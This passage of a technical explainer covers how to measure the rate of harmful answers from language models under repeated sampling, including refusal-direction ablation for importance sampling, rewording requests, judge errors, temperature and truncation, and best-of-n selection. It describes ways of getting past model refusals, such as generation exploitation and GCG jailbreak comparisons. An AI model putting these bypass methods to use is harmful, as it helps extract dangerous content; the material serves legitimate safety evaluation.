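The last four models differ by only four requests out of 313 in the greedy column, but by 56 percentage points after 10,000 samples.

These shares can be high even when harmful answers are rare. In a smaller test by Angell and colleagues, with 100 answers to each of 100 requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the requests. The rise from 11% at k = 100 to 74% at k = 10,000 suggests that, for more than half of the requests, p lies roughly between 0.7% and 0.007%, the soft thresholds for those two values of k. A person who made one of those requests once would almost certainly get a harmless answer, and all of them together would add well under one percentage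 point to the expected-harm score.

All five models are small by current standards, so the percentages may not carry over to the leading ones. But repeated sampling also did far better than a single greedy answer on the much larger Llama 3.1 70B in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), which combines repeated sampling with methods for attacking a model.

### Sampling from a less safe version of the model

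Millions of answers per model is too many for routine testing, and even 10,000 per request are too few when p is one in a million. Angell and colleagues reduce the number with importance sampling, an old statistical method for rare events. The tester samples from a different model that gives harmful answers more often, then corrects for the difference. The procedure has four steps:

1. Build an unsafe version of the model. The tester runs the original model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, records its internal activations, and subtracts one average from the other. The result is a direction in the activations that is associated with refusing. Removing part of this direction while the model writes makes it refuse less often, with no retraining.
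2. Choose how strongly to alter the model. On a tenth of the requests, the tester compares many settings and keeps the one that comes closest to producing the harmful answers that the original model would give, in similar proportions.
3. Sample answers from the unsafe version, and have the judge label them.
4. Give each harmful answer a weight, equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. Add up the weights and divide by the total number of answers, including the harmless ones.

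If P is the original model, Q is the unsafe version and h(y) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, the estimate from n answers is

p̂(x) = (1/n) · Σ h(yᵢ) · P(yᵢ | x) / Q(yᵢ | x)

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the unsafe version does so once in 5. Among 500 answers from the unsafe version, about 100 will be harmful. On average, each of these is 2,000 times less likely under the original model, so it gets a weight of 0.0005. The weights add up to about 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, which is the original model's true rate. If the tester had sampled 500 answers from the original model instead, they would have had a 95% chance of seeing no harmful ones.

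The correction works because an answer's probability under Q cancels out. If Q produces an answer 2,000 times as often as P does, that answer gets 1/2,000 of the weight, so it adds the right amount on average. The correction requires that Q can produce every harmful answer that P can.

A small difference between the models grows with the length of the answer, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the unsafe version makes each token 5% more likely, the two probabilities differ by a factor of about 17,000 after 200 tokens. When weights vary this much, a handful of answers can determine the whole estimate. One of the method's remedies is to let the unsafe version write only the opening of each answer and the original model write the rest, so that only the opening affects the weight. This often works because whether a model refuses depends largely on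 its first few words. The other remedy is to blend the two models' token probabilities. Altering the model more strongly makes harmful answers more common but also makes the weights more uneven, so the most dangerous version isn't the best one to sample from.

Angell and colleagues report that their method needs 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling to produce matching estimates, and that 500 answers are enough to estimate a p of around one in 10,000. With 500 weighted answers per request, they also found a nonzero p for more requests than ordinary sampling did with 1,000. They then tested the method on flattery and made-up facts, using 20 leading but innocent questions for each. It was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greatest when the fault was rare.

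Once a tester has estimated p for each prompt, the average of those estimates is the expected-harm score. The same estimates give a presence score at any k, even one much larger than the number of answers sampled, which the subset formula can't do. Calculating the presence score as 1 − (1 − p)^k brings back the downward bias, but for rare harm this is usually a smaller problem than having no estimate.

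The tester needs access to the model's weights to alter its activations and compute exact probabilities. Outsiders who can reach a commercial model only through its online service can't use the method, so for the most widely used models it is mainly a tool for the developer.

Its smallest estimates are also hard to check. The comparison with ordinary sampling used 10,000 answers per request and left out requests for which ordinary sampling found nothing harmful, so it tests the method only down to a p of about one in 10,000. The estimate of 5 in a trillion for one of Phi-4's requests is far too small to confirm by direct sampling. If the unsafe version hardly ever produces some type of harmful answer that the original model occasionally gives, the estimate will usually be too low, and the error can't be detected from the sampled answers.

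### The same request in other words

Estimates that take less computation make it practical to test many wordings of a request. Angell and colleagues asked another model, Grok-3, to rewrite 309 of the requests 25 times each. (It refused to rewrite the other four, which concerned biosecurity.) The rewrites mostly kept the original meaning and weren't attempts to trick the model being tested, but they often changed p by several orders of magnitude. For Phi-4, a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes had an estimated p of about one in a million. When the question asked how xenophobic beliefs could be "most potently spread", the estimate was 19%.

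Choosing the worst of 25 rewrites exaggerates the effect of a typical one and tends to select estimates that are too high by chance. But ordinary sampling confirmed that most of the difference was real. For each of 100 requests, the researchers sampled 100 answers to the original wording and 100 to the rewrite with the highest estimate. The share of requests with a harmful answer rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

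A precise estimate for one wording can therefore be a poor guide to the risk of the request. Suppose people use the original question about xenophobia and its 25 rewrites equally often, and all the wordings except the worst are practically safe. The average p is then about 0.7%, which is thousands of times higher than the estimate for the original. Presence scores have the same weakness, because testers can sample ten thousand answers to one wording and miss a harmful answer that a user would get within a few tries by rephrasing the question. For a fixed budget, it is often better to sample fewer answers per wording and test more wordings. The same estimates can help forecast the risk of requests that nobody has tested.

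### Rare prompts with a fixed answer

Research on this problem began with rare prompts. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studied models at temperature 0, where a given prompt always gets the same output. The probability p(x) that prompt x produces the bad output is then either 0 or 1. The uncertainty comes entirely from the prompt, and the expected-harm score is the share of prompts that lead to the bad output.

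To be able to check the estimates, Wu and Hilton used tiny models with one to four layers and replaced harm with a simple event, the model choosing one particular next token. They generated random prompts of eight kinds, such as strings of English words or fragments of Python code. They ran about 4.3 billion prompts of each kind to get near-exact probabilities, and kept target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then let each estimation method run the model only about 65,000 times, so ordinary sampling would nearly always have missed the target token.

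They compared importance sampling, which searched for prompts that produced the target token, with methods that needed no example of the rare event. One of the latter methods splits the model's final activations into two uncorrelated parts, treats them as independent, and recombines them in every possible pairing, so 65,000 runs yield about 4.3 billion artificial ones. Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling generally did best.

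Wu and Hilton nevertheless remained interested in the second approach because importance sampling fails if the search never finds a prompt that triggers the bad output, and those cases may matter most. They also explain that an event with a probability of one in a billion can matter because that figure holds only for the prompts in the test. A change in how people use the model, especially a deliberate one, can make the rare prompts common.

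### Bounds with a guarantee

An importance sampling estimate can be badly wrong by chance. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) computes a lower bound on p that holds however unlucky the search is. It treats all possible answers to a prompt as a tree in which each branch is a next token with a known probability. Adding up the probabilities of every harmful answer in the tree would give p exactly, but the tree is far too large. Adding up only those found so far gives a total that can't exceed p.

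The search prioritizes branches by their probability and by how closely the model's activations resemble those for known harmful answers. If this guidance is poor, the bound will be weak but still valid. Once the judge labels the beginning of an answer harmful, the method counts every continuation as harmful and moves on to other branches. In one experiment, the search found an odd token, "IAA", that led to harmful text whenever the model picked it. The model was so unlikely to pick this token that ordinary sampling would hardly ever have found it.

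The guaranteed lower bounds are very low. For a question to Llama 3.2 3B about how to rob a bank, the best bound put the probability of a harmful answer at no less than 1.3 in a million. Ordinary sampling with the same amount of computation found no harmful answer, which gave an upper limit of about 10% at 95% confidence. The true value could lie anywhere between these limits, which differ by a factor of about 75,000. More computation would narrow the range from both ends, since the experiment's budget was only 1,000 tokens, enough for a few dozen short answers.

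This type of bound proves that a harmful answer is possible and gives a minimum for both metrics. It can't show that a model is safe, because that would need an upper bound. Nazeri and colleagues take their upper limits from ordinary sampling, which hold only at a chosen confidence level. *C-SafeGen* (2026) certifies an upper bound on the risk of a particular generation setup, including its decoding rule and safety measures. It measures risk with a guardrail model, so the bound doesn't cover harmful answers that the guardrail fails to recognise.

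The guarantee in the lower bounds also depends on the judge. In several experiments by Nazeri and colleagues, an answer counted as harmful if it contained any of three listed terms. The bound is then a guaranteed minimum for the probability that an answer contains one of those terms, and such an answer could be useless to a criminal.

*Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler method that is faster but less rigorous. It follows at most the two most likely tokens at each step for eight steps, which produces at most 256 fragments. A model judges the fragments, and the method adds up the probabilities of those labelled harmful. The paper tests four models whose greedy answers to 100 harmful requests were all harmless. The total was 0.211 for Mistral-7B, 0.004 for two Qwen models and 0.002 for Llama-3.1-8B, so models with identical greedy scores differed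 by a factor of about a hundred.

Eight tokens are only a few words, so the judge often has to score an answer before its direction is clear, which may explain part of Mistral's high figure. The totals do carry some information about complete answers. Kapoor and colleagues compared them with the share of 100 full answers that a different judge labelled harmful, using a set of prompts that included wording meant to get around refusals. The rank correlation was between 0.53 and 0.73, depending on the model. That is high enough to help choose which prompts to test further, but not to replace sampling.

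### How judge errors affect each metric

All these methods rely on a judge, and the rarer the harm, the more a judge's mistakes matter. For a single answer, Chouldechova and colleagues give the rate that a tester should expect to measure:

measured rate = TPR · p + FPR · (1 − p)

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. An FPR of 0.1% adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the expected-harm score, but it makes 63% of perfectly safe prompts fail the presence metric at k = 1,000.

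Missed harm lowers the expected-harm score more than it lowers the failure rate at a large k. If a judge catches only half of the harmful answers, the expected-harm score falls by half. But a prompt with a p of 1% still fails a test with 1,000 samples 99.3% of the time, because the judge needs to catch only one of about ten harmful answers. So testers who report expected harm should worry more about missed harm when harm is common, while those who report presence at a large k should worry more about false alarms.

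False alarms also distort the expected-harm score when harm is very rare. If they add 0.1 percentage points to the measured rate, a true rate of 5% becomes 5.1%, but a true rate of 0.01% becomes 0.11%, which is 11 times too high. A developer who then made the model ten times safer would see almost no improvement in the score, because nearly everything the judge flagged was harmless.

These calculations assume that the judge makes mistakes independently and equally often on every prompt, but real judges tend to repeat a mistake on similar answers. If all the false alarms fall on a few prompts, they distort the presence score much less, just as model B had a lower presence score than model A because its harmful answers were all on a few prompts. Repeated flags on one prompt are then poor evidence of harm, because the judge may have made the same mistake each time.

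A judge's errors can also differ between models. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each give harmful answers 50% of the time, and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but it makes different kinds of mistakes on each, so the measured rates are 60% and 46%. They also cite a real case in which two judges often mistook a harmless habit of Claude 2.1 for compliance, but rarely made this error with other models.

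How often repeated sampling appears to break safeguards can depend heavily on how the answers are judged. In the test by Nguyen and colleagues with 100 answers per request, a search for refusal phrases counted a success on every request, a trained classifier on 80% of them, and a Qwen3 judge model on half. A member of the team who read the answers put the share at about 42%.

The phrase search doesn't look for harm at all, so its 100% isn't a false-positive problem in the usual sense. One person arrived at the 42% informally, using their own criteria, but their judgments agreed closely with the Qwen3 judge's on the requests that the judge had counted as successes. Repeated sampling therefore uncovered harmful answers in this experiment, but for fewer than half as many requests as the phrase search indicated.

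### Whether false alarms explain the 10,000-sample result

With 10,000 answers per request, even a tiny false-positive rate could produce a high score. If Llama-3.1-8B had never given a harmful answer, a judge that wrongly flagged one answer in about 7,400 would still have produced its score of 74.0%. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that model judges make mistakes, but they don't report having people check the flagged answers. Importance sampling and ordinary sampling agreed, but both used the same judge, so their agreement doesn't show that the judge was accurate.

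The results for the other models provide a partial check on the judge's false alarms. In the same test with the same judge, only 17.9% of requests to Olmo-3-7B had a flagged answer. If the judge made independent errors at one rate for all models and requests, that rate can't have been much above one in 50,000, or false alarms alone would have pushed Olmo's score higher. At that rate, false alarms would have flagged at most 17.9% of the requests to which Llama-3.1-8B gave only harmless answers. At least about 68% of Llama's requests must then have drawn a truly harmful answer, which is close to the reported 74.0%.

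This argument fails if the judge is more likely to mislabel harmless answers from Llama than from Olmo, which is quite possible. One of the Llama-3.1-8B answers that the judge labelled harmful starts with a warning that fake identity documents are illegal, then offers general steps "for educational purposes". People could reasonably disagree about whether such a vague answer is harmful. If Olmo refuses more bluntly, it would produce fewer borderline answers, and we could learn little from its low score about the judge's errors on Llama.

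*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives a stronger reason for doubt. People labeled 6,642 answers that StrongREJECT, the judge Angell and colleagues used, had flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, 78% were harmless, but its printed percentages put the figure at 22%. The reported number of answers falls steadily from the least harmful human score to the most harmful, which fits 78% much better. On either figure, a substantial share of the flagged answers were false alarms. The paper found that attacks with very many attempts, up to 10,000 per request, benefited most from these errors.

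Neither percentage applies directly to the 10,000-sample experiment. Most of the 6,642 answers came from attacks, which can garble a model's output and lead the judge to mis-score it. The cut-off was also a score above 0.5 instead of 0.75 or higher. The experiment with unaltered requests probably had a smaller share of false alarms, but nobody has measured that share.

Judge error is very unlikely to explain all of the large increase over greedy decoding. For that to happen, every answer judged harmful would have to be a false alarm, and the judge would have to raise false alarms several times more often on some models than on others. The ranking of similar models is much less certain. One extra false alarm per 30,000 answers from Llama-3.1-8B would account for its ten-point gap with Qwen2.5-7B, and no ordinary check of a judge could detect so small a difference.

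Human review would settle most of this with modest effort. For the presence metric, a reviewer needs to confirm only one harmful answer per request. Llama-3.1-8B had about 232 flagged requests, so even reading ten flagged answers for each would require reading at most about 2,320 of the 3.1 million answers. For the expected-harm metric, reviewers can label a random sample of the flagged answers and multiply the measured rate by the share they confirm, a correction that *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends for attack success rates. Reviewing flagged answers removes false alarms, but finding harmful answers that the judge missed would require reading large numbers of unflagged answers, nearly all of them refusals.

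## Temperature and truncation

A harm probability p(x) applies only to the sampling settings used to measure it. The two most important settings are temperature, which controls how strongly the model favours its most likely next tokens, and truncation, which removes the unlikely ones. Changing either setting does not change the model, but it can change one metric a lot and the other very little.

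### How temperature changes the odds

Before picking a token, the model gives every token v in its vocabulary a score z(v). The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, after dividing each by the temperature T:

P_T(v) = exp(z(v)/T) / Σ exp(z(u)/T), summed over every token u

At T = 1, these are the model's own probabilities. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) uses an equivalent form, which raises each of those probabilities to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1.

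Suppose the model has only two choices, a safe answer and a harmful one with probability p. Temperature then acts on the odds of harm:

p_T / (1 − p_T) = [p / (1 − p)]^(1/T)

If p is 1% at T = 1, the odds are 1 to 99. Lowering T to 0.5 squares them to 1 to 9,801, so p falls to 0.01%. Raising T to 2 takes their square root, about 1 to 10, so p rises to 9.1%. Probabilities above 50% move the other way, so a p of 95% becomes 99.7% at T = 0.5 and 81% at T = 2. In a two-way choice, raising the temperature therefore moves both probabilities towards 50%, and lowering it moves them towards 0 and 100%.

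Whole answers don't follow this formula exactly, because the software applies temperature to one token at a time. Suppose a harmful answer requires two choices in a row, each with a 10% probability. The answer's probability at T = 1 is again 1%, but at T = 2 each choice rises to 25% and the answer to only 6.3%. The result can also be much higher than the formula gives. If the model's 1% chance of a harmful answer is split evenly over 100 different first tokens, raising T to 2 lifts the total to about 50%, because each of those tokens gains separately.

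*Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves that lowering the temperature token by token generally differs from sharpening the probabilities of complete answers. In its example with two-token texts, the two procedures favour different first tokens.

High temperatures also make answers less coherent, which limits how useful a harmful answer can be. Suppose each token has a 0.1% chance of being nonsense at T = 1. A 200-token answer then has an 82% chance of containing no nonsense. At T = 2, the two-way formula raises the chance of nonsense to 3.1% per token, and the chance of an answer with none falls to 0.2%. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, saw coherence fall in a trial run of Llama-3.1-8B with its default truncation. Their detector flagged 70.5% of the model's answers as garbled at T = 1.5 and 99.97% at T = 2.

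### When only the presence score moves

Suppose a model has a harm probability of 95% on 20% of a test's prompts and 0.1% on the other 80%. The table applies the two-way formula to each group.

| Temperature | p on the bad 20% | p on the other 80% | Expected-harm score | Presence at k = 49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.7% | 0.0001% | 19.9% | 20.0% |
| 1 | 95% | 0.1% | 19.1% | 23.8% |
| 2 | 81.3% | 3.1% | 18.7% | 82.6% |

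Raising the temperature from T = 1 to T = 2 makes the bad prompts about 14 percentage points safer and the others 3 points more dangerous. There are four times as many of the others, so the changes nearly cancel in the average.

These changes don't cancel out in the presence score. A bad prompt still fails almost every time, because 49 answers that each have an 81% chance of being harmful will almost certainly include a harmful one. The chance of failing rises from 5% to 78% for each of the other prompts.

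Asking each question once would show almost no difference between the two temperatures, but asking each one 49 times would produce at least one harmful answer to most questions at T = 2 and to fewer than a quarter at T = 1.

The flat average depends on the mix of prompts. Without the bad 20%, the expected-harm score would rise about thirtyfold, from 0.1% to 3.1%.

### An experiment with 49 decoding settings

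The temperature experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues shows this pattern in real models. They tested the chat versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on 100 harmful prompts from MaliciousInstruct. They sampled 49 answers per prompt at each of 49 decoding settings, which varied the temperature or the truncation, for a total of about 240,000 answers per model. They then added temperatures of 1.5 and 2.

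For the 13-billion-parameter model, the success rate of a single answer stayed near 0.2 at every setting except the highest temperatures. The share of prompts for which at least one of 49 answers succeeded rose with temperature and with looser truncation. The success probability fell for many prompts but rose from practically zero to slightly above zero for others.

The smaller model fits the pattern less well because its single-answer success rate also rose noticeably with temperature. A tester therefore can't assume that the expected-harm score will stay flat.

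Howard and colleagues tested seven newer open models, using only the prompts that each model refused under greedy decoding. This selection leaves out the prompts that usually go wrong. They sampled ten answers per prompt at three temperatures. The table gives results for four of the models, pooled over three test sets.

| Model | Single answers that lost the refusal, T = 1 | Same, T = 2 | Prompts with a non-refusal in ten answers, T = 1 | Same, T = 2 |
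|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 2.3% | 4.5% | 6.8% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3% | 7.9% | 3.2% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 5.0% | 15.0% | 14.2% | 28.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.5% | 13.0% | 16.9% | 38.2% |

Both measures rise here, as the formula predicts, because a prompt that the model refuses under greedy decoding usually has a low p, and a higher temperature raises low probabilities.

Llama had the best results of the four at T = 1 but fell behind Gemma-4-12B at T = 2, so a buyer's choice between them could depend on the test temperature. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Howard and colleagues gave Llama a different truncation rule to keep its answers readable.

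These figures measure refusals, not harm. Some of the refused prompts were harmless, and answering those is an improvement. The single-answer columns count garbled text as a lost refusal, while the ten-answer columns exclude it. This may partly explain why Llama's ten-answer figure at T = 2 is 15.6%, when independent losses of 7.9% on every prompt would give 56%. Another possible reason is that the same few prompts lose their refusals repeatedly.

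In Larsen's experiment with four small models, full compliance with harmful requests was lowest at the highest temperature tested (3.0% of answers at T = 1), but the labels also varied most from run to run at that temperature. Larsen suggests that answers at T = 1 may have been less coherent. Another possible explanation, based on the two-way formula, is that requests with a high p became safer while those with a low p became less predictable. However, a label can also change when a model switches between refusing and partly answering, so a changed label doesn't necessarily mean a harmful answer.

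### One answer against 392

Chouldechova and colleagues ran their experiment to check a well-known comparison. *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (Huang, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) had shown that changing the decoding settings was enough to get harmful answers from models trained to refuse. It compared this method, called generation exploitation, with GCG, an attack that searches for a string of odd characters to add to a request. On the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, generation exploitation had a success rate of 0.89, compared with 0.31 for GCG.

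The two figures came from different procedures. For generation exploitation, the researchers sampled 8 answers at each of 49 settings, or 392 per request. A scoring model picked the most promising answer, and a judge decided whether it was harmful. For GCG, they ran 500 steps of the search, sampled one answer with the final string, and gave that answer to the judge. The 0.89 is therefore close to a presence score at k = 392, while the 0.31 is a single-answer score.

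Chouldechova and colleagues object that these rates can't show which attack is better. A request with a p of 1% has a 98% chance of producing at least one harmful answer in 392 draws, so any attack on a model that samples at random will look stronger if it gets more draws. They suggest giving GCG a comparable number of chances by testing 392 of the 500 strings it produces as it runs.

Their own results suggest that the extra draws account for much of the gap. Plain requests to the same model succeeded about 20% of the time with a single answer, which is below GCG's 31%, although the two figures come from separate experiments. They conclude that high-temperature sampling combined with many draws produces the high rates, and that the decoding settings alone don't make a harmful answer more likely.

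An attacker could reasonably prefer generation exploitation to GCG, because 392 ordinary answers are easy to get, while GCG needs access to the model's weights and a lot of computation. Testing this argument requires comparing the two methods with the same amount of computation. Matching the number of answers wouldn't be enough, because each step of GCG's search takes computation that an ordinary answer doesn't.

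The same objection applies to attacks that researchers compare with a weak baseline. *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu et al., 2024) allowed 17 attacks about 50 attempts per request but allowed the plain requests only one. On the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, the plain requests had a success rate of 0.31 and the best attack had 0.88. When Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each plain request at T = 2, the plain requests' success rate rose to 0.83, well above the rates for most of the 17 attacks.

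They used a different judge, so 0.83 and 0.88 aren't strictly comparable. Many of the 160 requests were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps, so neither figure measures danger well. But both figures come from the same requests, and an attack adds little if it doesn't clearly outperform plain repetition.

### What truncation can hide

Under the softmax formula, every token has a nonzero probability at any temperature above zero. Truncation sets some of these probabilities to zero and rescales the others to add up to one. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens (this k is unrelated to the number of answers in a presence score). Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, such as 0.95.

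In the earlier phishing example, the first token has a 98% chance of opening a refusal and a 2% chance of being "Sure". If every harmful answer starts with "Sure", then p(x) is 2% without truncation. Top-p at 0.95 removes "Sure" because the refusal token alone exceeds the threshold. p(x) then falls to zero, and no amount of sampling at that setting will produce a harmful answer. Top-k at 20 keeps "Sure", so p(x) stays at 2%.

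A presence score of zero is correct for the first setup, but it applies only to those sampling settings. Anyone who runs the same model without truncation will get a harmful answer about once in 50 tries. The expected-harm score also falls to zero, but people already read it as a rate under particular conditions. They are more likely to misread the presence score as a statement about what the model can produce.

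The protection can also disappear suddenly. If a user rewords the request and the probability of "Sure" rises from 2% to 6%, the refusal token falls to 94%, below the 0.95 threshold. Truncation then keeps "Sure", and p(x) jumps from zero to 6%. Temperature can have the same effect if the software applies it before truncation. At T = 2, the original odds of 1 to 49 become 1 to 7, so p(x) rises from zero to 12.5%. If the software truncates first, "Sure" is excluded at every temperature.

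*Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (2025) notes that nearly all jailbreak research tests only greedy decoding. It found harmful answers more often with top-k sampling than with top-p sampling on the same model.

Common truncation settings don't remove all harmful answers, however. Nguyen and colleagues found a harmful answer to half of 50 plain requests with top-k set to 40, top-p to 0.9 and temperature to 0.8. A harmful answer can survive such settings if the model is fairly unsure whether to refuse, or if the answer starts with neutral words and turns harmful later.

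Default truncation settings differ between models, so a comparison at default settings reflects those settings as well as the models themselves. Howard and colleagues list defaults of top-p 0.8 and top-k 20 for Qwen2.5-7B, and top-p 0.95 and top-k 64 for the Gemma 4 models. The Qwen defaults remove more of the unlikely tokens, so a rare harmful opening that the Gemma defaults would allow might never appear. Testers should keep the defaults if they want to know how the products behave, but use the same settings for every model, preferably with truncation off, if they want to compare the models themselves.

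### Why greedy tests mislead both metrics

Greedy decoding is the extreme case of both settings, reached when the temperature approaches zero or top-k keeps a single token. Each prompt then has one answer, apart from small numerical differences between runs, so p(x) is either 0 or 1. The expected-harm score and the presence score at every k both equal the share of prompts whose greedy answer is harmful. If users get sampled answers, this number can be wrong for both metrics.

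Model A from the earlier comparison, which has a p of 1% on every prompt, would normally score 0% on both metrics under greedy decoding. Greedy decoding can also overstate harm. If a model chooses between one harmful and one safe answer, with a p of 60% on every prompt, its greedy score is 100%, although 40% of sampled answers are safe.

Greedy decoding can even produce a refusal when most sampled answers would be harmful. Suppose refusals all start with the same token, which has a probability of 40%, and harmful answers start with one of six other tokens, each with a probability of 10%. Greedy decoding picks the refusal token because it is the most probable, but 60% of sampled answers are harmful. Real refusals tend to share an opening. Howard and colleagues report that 87 of 91 greedy refusals of harmful requests by Qwen2.5-7B began with "I'm sorry, but I". If harmful answers begin in more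 varied ways, greedy tests will tend to make models look safer than they are.

*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes one prompt with a safe greedy answer and 3 harmful answers among 16 samples. It estimates a harm probability of about 19%, which implies a chance above 95% of at least one harmful answer in 16 samples. With so few samples, the true harm probability could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 46%. But even at 4%, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 16 samples is nearly one in two, while the estimate from the greedy answer alone is zero. Angell and colleagues compared greedy answers with 10,000 samples per request and found that this kind of error can be very large across many prompts.

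Testers like greedy decoding (T = 0) because it takes little compute and the results are easy to repeat. For Llama-3.1-8B, Larsen found that the label of one greedy answer matched the majority label of five greedy runs for 98.7% of requests. At T = 1, one sampled answer matched the majority of five for only 90.3%. Larsen concludes that one answer per request is enough under greedy decoding. That holds for measuring how the model behaves under greedy decoding, but being repeatable does not make a result at T = 0 a more accurate estimate of behavior at T = 1.

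The answers are less repeatable than their labels. Llama-3.1-8B gave identical text in all five greedy runs for 73.4% of requests, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for only 17.6%. Chouldechova and colleagues also got varying answers when top-k kept a single token, possibly because they had split the model across several graphics cards and used low-precision arithmetic.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend greedy decoding as a control but not as the only test when users normally get sampled answers. For example, a greedy run is useful for checking whether an update changed a model's most likely answer, because the comparison has no sampling noise.

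### Who controls the settings

If a company fixes the temperature and truncation for all users, testers can measure both metrics at those settings and ignore others. Some companies have done this for certain models. OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many companies' models, says Claude Opus 4.7 ignores any temperature, top-p or top-k setting. On OpenAI's developer forum, a user in *Temperature in GPT-5 models* quotes an error message from GPT-5 nano, which accepts only the default temperature of 1. According to another thread, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, OpenAI's reasoning models generally allow no sampling settings, but GPT-5.2 accepts temperature and top-p when reasoning is off. A tester may therefore need to measure one model under several configurations.

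When users can choose the settings, the expected-harm metric, unlike the counting metric, requires data on how often people use each setting. Suppose a prompt has a p of 0.1% at T = 1 and 3.1% at T = 2, and 5% of its uses are at T = 2. The average p is then about 0.25%, and a test only at T = 1, the most popular setting, would miss the roughly 60% of the harm that occurs at T = 2.

The presence metric should be measured at the most dangerous setting that a determined user could choose. The same prompt takes about 1,000 tries on average to produce a harmful answer at T = 1, but only about 33 at T = 2. The most dangerous setting differs between prompts, because a higher temperature lowers p where it is already above 50%. A tester should therefore try several settings on each prompt and state which ones the score covers. For a model with downloadable weights, these settings must include sampling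 without truncation, whatever the developer recommends.

Howard and colleagues propose a way for developers to offer high temperatures with less added risk. The system first generates the start of a greedy answer. If it looks like a refusal, the system completes and delivers it. Otherwise, the system discards the greedy text and samples normally. Among prompts that the models refused under greedy decoding, the share that got at least one non-refusal in ten answers at T = 2 fell from 14.5–38.2%, depending on the model, to 1.5–11.9%. The check also makes a greedy test more informative, because users then receive most of the refusals that the test finds. It doesn't help with prompts that the model already answers harmfully under greedy decoding, and anyone who runs the weights themselves can leave it out.

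## Systems that generate several answers and deliver one

Some systems sample several answers to each prompt but show the user only one. The simplest method is best-of-n selection. The model writes n answers independently, a scoring model rates each one for quality, and the system delivers the highest-scoring one. Developers often call the scoring model a reward model, because they also use such models to reward good answers during training. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) call best-of-n one of the most widely used ways to improve a model's answers without retraining it, in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*.

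The harm probability p(x) is the chance that one sampled answer is harmful, but the user receives an answer that a scorer selected from n samples. The chance that this selected answer is harmful, called delivered harm, depends on p(x), n and how the scorer ranks answers.

### Three simple scorers

Suppose each of the n candidate answers is harmful with probability p. If the scorer always ranks harmful answers above harmless ones, the system delivers a harmful answer whenever any candidate is harmful. The probability of delivering a harmful answer is then 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is the presence formula with n in place of k.

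If the scores are unrelated to harm, selecting by score is equivalent to picking a candidate at random, and the probability of delivering a harmful answer stays at p. If the scorer always ranks harmful answers last, the system delivers one only when all n candidates are harmful, which has probability p^n.

With p = 1% and n = 16, the system delivers a harmful answer 14.9% of the time if the scorer ranks harmful answers first, 1% of the time if it ignores harm, and almost never if it ranks them last. The same model can therefore be part of a fairly dangerous product or a very safe one, depending on the scorer.

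Every other scorer gives a result between p^n and 1 − (1 − p)^n, because a system can deliver a harmful answer only if the candidate set contains one, and must deliver one if every candidate is harmful. So the probability that the candidate set contains a harmful answer is an upper bound on the probability that the system delivers one.

The range also depends on how a model's risk is spread over prompts. Model A from the earlier comparison has a p of 1% on every prompt, so its delivered harm at n = 16 ranges from practically zero with a good scorer to 14.9% with the worst possible one. Model B always fails on 1% of prompts and never on the rest. Its delivered harm is 1% for any scorer and any n, because the candidates for a given prompt are either all harmful or all safe.

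### When harmful answers score fairly well

Suppose every harmful answer scores higher than a share u of the safe answers and lower than the rest. The system delivers a harmful answer if at least one candidate is harmful and no safe candidate scores above it.

A single draw is harmful with probability p, and is a safe answer with a lower score with probability (1 − p)u. The chance that all n draws fall into one of these two groups is (p + (1 − p)u)^n. This includes the case in which all n are low-scoring safe answers, which has to be subtracted:

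delivered harm = (p + (1 − p)u)^n − ((1 − p)u)^n

At u = 1 this becomes 1 − (1 − p)^n, and at u = 0 it becomes p^n. The table uses p = 1% and u = 0.9.

| n | Delivered harm | Presence in the candidate set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 4 | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| 8 | 3.7% | 7.7% |
| 16 | 3.1% | 14.9% |
| 64 | 0.065% | 47% |

Delivered harm rises at first as the system generates more answers, because a harmful answer that ranks above 90% of safe answers is usually the top answer in a small group. In a group of 64 it almost never is, because at least one safe answer almost certainly ranks above it.

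Raising the number of generated answers from 8 to 64 would make this product more than 50 times safer for its users, even though the chance that at least one answer is harmful would rise from 7.7% to 47%. Going from one answer to eight would almost quadruple the harm, but a test on single samples would still show a 1% rate.

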